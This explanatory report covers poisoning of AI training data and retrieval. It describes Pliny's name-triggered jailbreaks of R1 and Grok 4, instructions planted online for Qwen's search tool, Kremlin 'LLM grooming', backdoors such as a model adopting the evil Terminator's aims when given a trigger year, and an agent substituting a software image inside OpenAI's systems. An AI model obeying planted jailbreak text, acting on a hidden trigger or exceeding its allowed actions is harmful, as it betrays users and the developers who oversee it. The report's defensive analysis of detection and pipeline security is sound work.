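*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes a prompt that made R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ignore its safety rules. The article appeared in February 2025 on the website of 0DIN, which pays people to report flaws in AI models. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of someone who publishes such prompts, known as jailbreaks. The R1 prompt named Pliny's account, told the model to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models, and asked it to liberate itself in the same way. It worked without an internet connection, so R1 couldn't have looked the jailbreaks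 up.

Pliny had a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The article concludes that DeepSeek trained R1 on it and that this taught the model to drop its rules. The timing also matched a prediction by Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI. In July 2024 he had suggested that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models, and the R1 jailbreak came to light in late January 2025.

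R1 probably learned something about Pliny in training, but that doesn't show that the repository changed the model's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny didn't inspect DeepSeek's training data, so R1 might have learned the name from social media or news articles. They also didn't report trying the prompt on a comparable model that hadn't been trained on the repository. The prompt asks for the behaviour, and a model with weak safety training might comply whatever name the user gave.

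A better test would compare R1 with an older model, trained before the repository existed, and would repeat the prompt with an invented name:

effect of the repository ≈ (R1's rate − older model's rate, with Pliny's name) − (R1's rate − older model's rate, with the invented name)

Each rate is how often the model breaks its rules. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general difference in how easy the two models are to jailbreak. The result could still include the effect of other people's posts about Pliny.

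Around the same time, Pliny jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max and got it to produce obscene song lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that some observers called this training-data poisoning too. But Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier, which makes this a case of indirect prompt injection rather than poisoning. It also makes intent in the R1 case harder to judge, because Pliny was evidently publishing some text for AI systems to find.

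Banerjee reports a similar effect in xAI's Grok 4. xAI had trained the model on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were common, and a very short prompt based on Pliny's name was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee considers this an accident and knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories. If Banerjee is right, Grok 4 acquired a working backdoor from posts that nobody had planted for that purpose. But Banerjee mentions no comparison with another model or another name, and doesn't say whether Grok could search X during the test.

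### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish stories from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The network published about 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites, which is one reason researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems. Flooding the web to influence language models is known as "LLM grooming".

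In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez report that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His speech shows that propagandists had the idea, but it is weak evidence of what the network's operators intended.

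Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests they meant pages that a chatbot looks up while answering. Some coverage, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), presented this as a claim about training. The audit counted false answers but couldn't show whether training or retrieval had produced them.

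A follow-up study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), found a much smaller problem. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. About a third of the other answers that cited a Pravda site presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it some undeserved credibility.

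Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, and another five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. The Pravda citations appeared in answers to these ten. The other three questions covered well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search finds mostly poor sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

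Gaps in coverage and deliberate manipulation can both contribute, since a propagandist could choose subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely here, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their study was also small, and because it used chatbots connected to search engines, it provides little evidence about what the models had learned in training.

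Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda articles had entered training data and changed a model. If a model did repeat a Kremlin claim from memory, it would be hard to trace the claim to the Pravda network, because the same stories appear in the original outlets. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled media in FineWeb, the public training set. At least one developer, Bergmanis and colleagues, removed the network's sites from its training data, but didn't train a second model with the pages left in to test whether removing them made a difference.

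### Search results or training data?

A web page can change a chatbot's answers within a day if the chatbot searches the web. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the piece's title, the chatbots must have found the page through search, because a day is far too short for a developer to collect the page, train a model on it and release that model.

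Measurements from 2026 vary widely, mainly because the researchers asked different questions. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used false claims from current events. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a study by the British think tank Demos, which took its claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) counted the sources that AI assistants cited about Latvia's parliamentary election.

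| Source and month | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January | 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in the news | Repeated them more than 28% of the time |
| NPR, July | 6 chatbots on 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | Debunked them about three-quarters of the time |
| Nilsson-Julien, July | 5 models on 50 claims from the fake organisation | 16.6% of answers served its interests; 52% rejected or debunked the claims |
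| Global Disinformation Index, October | 2 models on contested subjects with little coverage | Repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November | 18,263 answers from 4 assistants | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |

The 70% figure is a worst case because the researchers looked for subjects where propaganda had little competition. Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* that earlier studies overstated the problem by relying on a few questions and manual checks. Their larger automated audit, published in December, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than those studies suggested. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

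Search probably explains most of what these studies found. All the chatbots in NPR's test had web access. In Latvia, citations of hostile-state sources didn't increase as the election approached, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve information. Mezha reported that NewsGuard's Sadeghi also linked a rise in false answers to chatbots' use of live search. Search can change a model's answers without any retraining. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims.

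Turning search off would isolate what a model learned in training, but it wouldn't reveal which data the model learned it from. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. These answers could easily mislead anyone trying to infer what data the models were trained on.

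### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (2026) provides the strongest evidence about released models. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training set made from web crawls, for long passages matching 530,694 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and 198,872 from an official news app. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the copies.

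Commercial developers don't publish their training sets, so the researchers looked for traces of the state-coordinated articles in the models' output. They picked 20-word phrases distinctive of the articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. A model is unlikely to complete such a phrase unless the text was in its training data. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete such phrases at higher rates, although that may partly be because they memorise more text of every kind.

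To test whether the articles could change a model's answers, Waight and colleagues did extra pretraining on copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. Some copies trained on scripted articles, some on unscripted state-controlled news about similar subjects from the same dates, and some on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the answers more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The comparison with similar news shows that the shift wasn't just a result of training on more Chinese text.

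Commercial chatbots showed a matching pattern. GPT-3.5 described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English, including on questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders, models were also more positive about governments with tighter control of the media when asked in the country's language. These comparisons are correlations. Waight and colleagues say that each of their six studies, taken alone, could have another explanation, but they argue that influence through training data best fits all six.

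That influence isn't data poisoning, because Waight and colleagues judge that it has been unintentional so far. But it shows that text published by one organisation can get into training at scale and probably change commercial models. They warn that governments may now try to do this deliberately. Governments' English-language material also faces less competition than it used to. Li and colleagues found that state media made up a small share of FineWeb's English pages throughout, 0.36% in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. The share climbed sharply from late 2024, which they attribute to publishers, mostly independent ones, blocking web crawlers.

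### Campaigns to poison crawlers

Opponents of AI have been more open about their aims than propagandists have. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted text and code. An anonymous source cited by Futurism said its members work for major US AI companies. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, also created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

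None of these campaigns has demonstrably changed a model through training. The best-known success of such groups was getting a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI search summary from DuckDuckGo. That was probably another effect of live search, and the company can correct it without retraining a model.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* found only 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl. If all 14 had ended up in a collection as large as Olmo 3's after deduplication, they would have made up about one document in 690 million. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and under Halder and colleagues' power law, a share that small would probably do almost no damage of that kind. But AI companies' own crawlers may have collected much more of the project's text than Common Crawl did.

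### Why a real case is hard to confirm

Most training sets are private, so outsiders usually can't check whether a planted page is in one. They can test whether a model has memorised the text, as Waight and colleagues did, but this works best for passages that appear on many pages. A model could learn a behaviour from a few hundred differently worded documents without memorising any of them.

A developer may release a model months after collecting the data, and by then it has usually also changed the filters, data mixture and post-training, so an outsider who sees a difference between two versions can't easily tell which change caused it. Developers also retire models before anyone finishes studying them. Waight and colleagues ran their original audits in 2023 and 2024 but published them in May 2026, and OpenAI said it had already retired the model in the Demos study.

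A company that discovers poisoning may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and Banerjee points out that attackers have no reason to advertise a successful operation. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Public claims of success may be overstated, because protest groups want to look effective, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

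A developer could settle most of these questions with evidence that outsiders don't have. It could search its saved training data for the suspect documents, check when they were added, and train two copies of a smaller model, one with the documents and one without. If only the copy trained on the documents showed the behaviour with web search turned off, the documents would be the likely cause. Proving that someone had planted them would still take other evidence, such as account records, messages or a confession.

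## How can developers keep poisoned data out?

Once developers have saved and recorded training data, they can make it very hard for anyone to change it unnoticed, but they have much weaker ways to keep out data that was already poisoned when they collected it. Most of the measures in the table come from ordinary computer security. Each closes one route and leaves another open, so a developer needs several of them, along with filters that search the content for poison.

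| Measure | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes in a published dataset | A new domain owner replaces a listed image | The image was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded it |
| Random or delayed snapshots | An attacker edits a page just before the snapshot program copies it | Nobody notices that the edit is malicious |
| Signed provenance records | An intruder swaps a file or poses as a trusted source | An intruder takes over the process that signs the files |
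| Approval by two people | One insider or stolen account changes a filter or source list | The second person doesn't spot the problem |
| Write-once storage | An intruder edits saved data | An intruder points the training run at a different file |
| Tamper-evident logs | An intruder hides a change afterwards | The change still happens, and nobody reads the log in time |
| Separate access for each supplier | A breach at one supplier spreads to other data | The supplier's own delivery contains poison |

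### Checking that a file hasn't changed

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The maintainer of a dataset publishes the code for each file, and a developer who downloads the file later computes it again:

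accept the file only if hash(file now) = hash(file when recorded)

Suppose a maintainer records a code computed from a photo of an apple in 2022, and the website's next owner replaces the photo in 2026. The new picture's code doesn't match the recorded one, so the developer discards the picture. But if the original photo was already misleading in 2022, it will pass every later check because the recorded code was computed from it.

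Strict hash checking also discards good data, because honest websites change their images too. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer that enforced the hashes would discard 62% of the images it could still download. Many of those were probably still useful, since resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash. Expired domains hosted only about 1% of the dataset in 2022, so the check would remove far more good data than bad.

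A developer could instead discard only the images whose domain has changed owners since the maintainer compiled the list. That would keep most of the images that had changed harmlessly, but it would miss any image that an attacker had replaced by hacking a website.

Many downloaders skip the check. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that came with hashes. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and one of those two required the user to run a separate program. The researchers have since added a verification option to the tool that made about 75% of the image requests they recorded.

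Hashes also fail if an attacker alters the published list that contains them. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of every version of a dataset, so a compromised maintainer couldn't quietly send one developer a different list from everyone else's.

### Taking away the attacker's timing

Hashes can't protect a Wikipedia snapshot from an edit made just before copying, because the snapshot is the first version that anyone records. Carlini and colleagues propose changing the timing instead. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker couldn't predict when the program would reach a particular article and would have to keep the edit in place all day. Editors in the study took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, which gives:

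share of articles protected ≈ 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

The English snapshot already took nearly a day, so this would add relatively little time. The estimate assumes that attackers don't use new accounts to restore their edits each time an editor removes them.

The other option is to copy the articles, hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Edits from anyone else wouldn't count, since attackers could use the delay to remove good text. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would catch 90% of bad edits if they had a day to correct them, compared with 50% if they had five minutes.

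Under either proposal, about 10% of bad edits would remain. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier, deliberately low estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Attackers could also target smaller language editions or articles that few people watch, or make changes too subtle for a moderator to catch.

The open web has no moderators and no trusted original to check copies against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers keep an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites. The NSA and its partner agencies repeat this suggestion. For pretraining text, however, the rule would exclude most original writing and admit anything that enough sites copy. The Chinese state articles that Waight and colleagues traced would probably pass, because copies had spread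 far beyond government and news sites.

### Recording where data came from

A provenance record shows where data came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the URL and collection time of each web page. They also recommend recording which model produced each synthetic sample, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base model. Finally, they recommend logging every filter and transformation, so that investigators who later find poison can work out where it entered.

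The NSA recommends signing these records. A digital signature combines a file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that somebody used the secret key to sign that exact file. An intruder might replace both a file and the hash stored beside it, but can't produce a valid new signature without the secret key.

The NSA also recommends that developers record each later change in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. When a training run opens the database, it checks the signature. If the check fails, staff should abort the run and audit the whole database. The check would catch an intruder who had edited the stored data directly, but not one who had used the developer's own signing process.

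### How the TanStack attackers obtained valid signatures

In May 2026, attackers hijacked TanStack's release system and published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). Each version carried a valid attestation, a signed statement of which system built the package and from what source.

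SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis from the project behind a standard for such statements, explains how the attackers combined three weaknesses:

1. An automated job ran code that an outsider had proposed, and gave it the project's own permissions.
2. That code altered a shared cache, a store of files that other jobs reuse.
3. TanStack's release job later loaded the altered cache. The attackers' code then ran inside the job, took the temporary credential that identified it, and used the credential to sign and publish the packages.

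The attestations therefore correctly named TanStack's repository and release job, and a customer who checked for the expected source would have accepted the packages.

Several reports described the attestations as meeting Level 3 of SLSA's standard, but SLSA says the build system reached only Level 2. A Level 2 attestation shows that a package came from the right repository and a hosted build service, which stops an impostor from passing off a lookalike. Level 3 also requires build jobs to be isolated, so that one job can't alter another's cache and no job can reach the signing key. SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing because the attackers needed the shared cache to reach the credential. Isolation wouldn't have helped if the attackers had got malicious code into TanStack's source,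 because the system would have built that code as written.

The best warning sign was the failed release jobs, not the signatures. Both jobs failed because a test had found a problem, but the attackers' code had already published the packages. SLSA says an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have detected the attack within minutes.

A training pipeline could fail in the same way. If an intruder's code runs inside a filtering job that signs the dataset it produces, the poisoned dataset will have a valid signature and a record that correctly names the job, its input and the time. Developers can copy the isolation that SLSA recommends by giving each job its own cache and keeping the signing key on a separate system. They can also block datasets from any job that failed or removed an unusual amount of text.

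### Rebuilding data to check it

SLSA also describes independent "rebuilders", who build the same software from the same source on their own computers. If the two results differ, somebody may have tampered with one of them. A second team could similarly rebuild a training dataset from the saved raw pages and compare the results.

Repeating the whole process would be expensive, but a sample might be enough. The team could pick finished documents at random, trace each one to its raw page, and produce it again. If an intruder altered or added *k* documents and the team rechecks a share *s* of the dataset, then:

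chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If 250 documents are poisoned, rechecking 1% of the data gives a 92% chance of finding at least one. For 90 poisoned examples, the top of the range in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, the chance is about 60%, but a developer can recheck all of a small post-training dataset. These illustrative figures assume that each step gives the same result every time, which is realistic for fixed filtering rules but less so when a language model rewrites the text. Rebuilding the data from the raw pages also misses any poison that was already in them.

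### Limiting who can change the pipeline

Separation of duties means that nobody can both make a sensitive change and approve it. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to authorise changes to datasets and filters. The same rule makes sense for source lists, crawler settings and mixing weights.

Approval works best for changes that a person can read. A reviewer can look up a website newly added to a source list or read a ten-line change to a filter, but can't read a 400-megabyte delivery of documents. For filters, the reviewer can also test the new version on data known to be poisoned, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing.

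Banerjee and Aarne would also split the filters between teams, with one team detecting spam, for example, and another looking for hidden messages. An insider on either team would then know only some of the filters a poisoned document has to pass. But they admit that this would make the teams less productive and might make the filters worse. It would also concentrate power in the few people who understood the whole pipeline, which is a problem given Banerjee and Aarne's concern about senior insiders.

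AI agents need similar limits, since developers increasingly let them write pipeline code. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, lists AI models among possible insider threats. If a model writes a change to a filter and another copy of it reviews the change, a backdoor in the model could affect both steps. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government agencies buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. A developer could review its pipeline code the same way.

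Write-once storage lets a program save a file but not change it later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with keeping copies in separate places and regularly checking the hashes. An intruder who can't edit the approved file might still change the settings so that training reads a different one, so the list of files for a training run needs the same protection as the files.

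Developers can reduce this risk by making programs request components by hash instead of by name. A job that specified the original hash would have rejected the software image that an agent substituted inside OpenAI's research systems in July. After the May attack, TanStack similarly specified the exact version of each outside component in its automated jobs. It also removed the risky type of job, required phishing-resistant login methods, and began scanning its job settings automatically.

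A tamper-evident log makes it difficult to hide a change afterwards. One common design links each entry to the one before it:

code for this entry = hash(this entry + code for the previous entry)

Changing an old entry changes its code and every code after it. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer has to keep copies of recent codes outside the log. The log records only what passes through it, and somebody still has to act on what it shows. For instance, OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents in the internal software store but let the test continue.

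### Keeping suppliers at a distance

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine bought data more closely than their own. The NSA says customers should consider asking for a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromised data, a supplier can sign it in good faith while an intruder is active, as one was at Mercor for six days.

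A record of every change would be more useful. If each expert signed their original answer and each later editor signed the new version, the developer could compare the delivered text with the original. In the project described earlier, where a language model polished the experts' answers, this comparison would show what the model had changed. Banerjee and Aarne say that methods for suppliers to prove the integrity of their data still need research. Signatures also can't expose an expert who plants the poison in the original answer.

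Isolating suppliers limits the damage from a break-in at one of them. A developer can give each supplier an account that can add new files to one folder but can't read, replace or delete anything. The developer can then hash each delivery on arrival and test the files on a separate system before moving them. These steps would stop an intruder at the supplier from altering old deliveries or reaching the web data, but the intruder could still poison the next delivery.

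Suppliers also hold information that could help an attacker. A developer could share grading instructions with the people who need them and keep its filters and data mixture private. But experts who aren't told what an example is for may write worse ones.

### Official guidance

The NSA and its partners wrote their May 2025 guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Much of it also applies to companies that train large models, but some of it doesn't. The agencies advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data to avoid it until some system for establishing trust exists. A developer of general-purpose language models could hardly follow this advice, because most of its pretraining text comes from the web.

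The agencies call filtering a best-effort task and say it isn't yet practical to prescribe exact methods for foundation models, the large general models that other systems build on. They would like developers to publish evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

Their advice on telling an attack from ordinary change is less reliable. They say that gradual changes in a system's performance usually mean the world has changed since the training data was collected, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attacker. This may be true of crude sabotage, but a backdoor can leave general performance almost unchanged, as it did in Hu and colleagues' models.

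The guidance relies on NIST for general security. It takes the six stages of an AI system's life, from planning to monitoring, from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and lists the data risks at each one. It also refers readers to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. These documents help an organisation decide who may open a file or how to encrypt it, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework yet sets out levels of protection against tampering with advanced AI models. They want NIST to write a voluntary one.

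They propose three levels, based on the resources of the attacker:

| Level | Attackers | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and insiders | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Ordinary operations by many foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Up to about $1 billion |

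The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a definition close to the first level, covering outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million. The glossary has no similar definition for attacks by states.

### What does EU law require?

The EU AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or tamper with ready-made models that developers build on. The article doesn't prescribe particular measures, and "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much protection is enough.

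These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final decision. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the change is in force, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the same dates.

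Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers systems for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, but doesn't directly cover the general-purpose models they may run on. The most powerful of those models fall under Article 55 and the voluntary code. The code's main security commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, but doesn't mention tampering. Under the code, developers should also check training data for tampering and carry out background checks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles.

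### What developers say they do

Developers' public accounts cover only parts of this problem. Reflection gives the most detail on training data, including the saved mixture and source records described earlier. OpenAI has described protections for the software it installs. Neither account shows who can change a filter or how many people have to approve the change.

Companies also share some information about threats. Banerjee and Aarne point to an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as evidence that developers see a need to work together. But the government isn't part of the agreement, which they say lacks the legal protection companies need to exchange sensitive details.

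### Government help and its limits

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market pressure alone will produce the protections they recommend. They want the US government to fund tests in which expert teams attack AI companies. They would model the tests on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses and led to the creation of an organization that eventually became US Cyber Command.

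The tests would have two parts, because few people are expert in both hacking and machine learning. Intelligence agencies would try to break into data stores and computing clusters, and private specialists would start with access and try to poison a model. The specialists would work on copies of the training system, since poisoning a real run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars. In early rounds, they would have full access and know the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages to show how much protection is enough.

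Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure how to test pretraining attacks. The poison has to survive every later stage, so a realistic test would require training a model from start to finish. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because pretraining data is the easiest kind for an outsider to reach.

The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be classified so that attackers couldn't use them, and companies would receive anonymised lessons. The public and most customers therefore wouldn't learn which developers had done badly.

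A second proposal is a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. The White House's AI Action Plan already calls for an information-sharing centre, but Banerjee and Aarne say it would serve industries that use AI and leave out the companies that develop it. They also want explicit protection from antitrust law, because a company that reports a poisoning attempt may have to reveal how it chooses its data. The centre would have to act quickly to help in cases like the LiteLLM attack, when the malicious packages were probably available for only about three hours. Banerjee and Aarne also call for new government research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody can fully trust.

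### Cost and speed

The main objection to many of these measures is that they slow down research. A team preparing a training run may try dozens of filters and mixtures, and waiting for a second person to approve each one would be a burden. Banerjee and Aarne accept that such friction discourages companies, and call for research into security tools that are easier to use.

Some measures need far more storage than others. One ambitious proposal is to record the parameters, the data and other details at every step of training, so that an auditor could check the whole process, but this would probably require too much storage at present. For example, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Keeping a fixed copy of the data takes much less space. The 23.8 trillion tokens that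 Reflection's model trained on would fit in about 95 terabytes at four bytes each.

Developers could also limit the delay by applying the strictest rules only to data for models they plan to release. Researchers could then experiment freely on copies, and a second person would review the filters, sources and mixture before the final run. The reviewer would need to rebuild the final dataset from the original sources instead of approving the experimental copy, because that copy could have been poisoned during the experiments.

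## Can poison be found and removed once it is in?

Developers can find crude poison in a dataset and some kinds of backdoor in a finished model, but no method can yet show that a model is clean. Removal works best when developers already know the trigger. If they don't, they can't test whether a removal has worked, and the surest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning and retrain it on clean data.

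### What filters look for in the data

Content filters check each training example on its own. A simple filter searches for listed words or patterns, while a more capable one uses a language model to flag examples that look harmful or manipulative. Anomaly detection compares examples with one another. It may flag words that are far more common than in a trusted dataset, or convert each example into numbers that represent its meaning and look for outliers and odd clusters.

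These methods work well against poison that contains a strange word or openly harmful text. When *Phantom Transfer* tested them on an older attack with a made-up trigger word, counting words caught every poisoned example with no false alarms. A language-model judge also caught them all, but flagged 6% of the clean examples.

False alarms are a bigger problem in large datasets. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are among the 9.7 billion that Olmo 3 had left after deduplication, and a filter catches 99.9% of poison while wrongly flagging 0.1% of good documents. It would flag 9.7 million good documents, or about 39,000 for each poisoned one. The developer could discard everything flagged without losing much data, but couldn't read it all to find out whether an attack had taken place. In a set of 4,000 bought examples, the same filter would flag about four good ones, which a person could check in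 minutes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that real filters with high detection rates often discard far more good data than this, which makes the model worse.

Filters can miss nearly all of some kinds of poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* tested 11 defences, including random deletion for comparison, on data that taught models to favour a chosen person, country or religion. One judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target, even when it was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. A less informed version of the judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so rates this low are very little evidence of poisoning.

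Filtering therefore hardly changed the result. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of answers after random deletion and in 56% after filtering by the informed judge. For Ronald Reagan, the figures were 80% and 64%. Even a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped only one of four attacks on a smaller model.

However, most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, so a supplier who provides 1% of a developer's examples might achieve little. The researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern, and a stronger judge than GPT-5.1-mini might do better.

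Inductive backdoors are harder still to filter, because neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the data. The model infers both from individually harmless examples. Banerjee describes a result from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) in which a model had learned to act like the good Terminator from the second film. If a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model took on the evil Terminator's aims instead, the opposite of what its training data showed.

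Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because the informed judge in *Phantom Transfer* flagged every poisoned example in two other datasets from Betley and colleagues' study, with almost no false alarms. But the researchers had told it what those datasets were designed to do, which a developer normally wouldn't know.

### Scanning a model for a backdoor

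A developer can also examine the trained model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on several signals:

- Poisoned models memorise their poison unusually well, so they often reproduce it, including the trigger, when they generate text from an almost empty prompt.
- A trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence each new token. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
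- The model's output becomes more predictable when the trigger is present, and differs from what it would normally write.

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model and looks for fragments that recur. It scores short pieces of these fragments on the attention and output signals, then adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts. If a candidate changes the model's answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor. It doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

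The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and had poisoned 45 of them itself. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms in a scan of 100,000 clean models.

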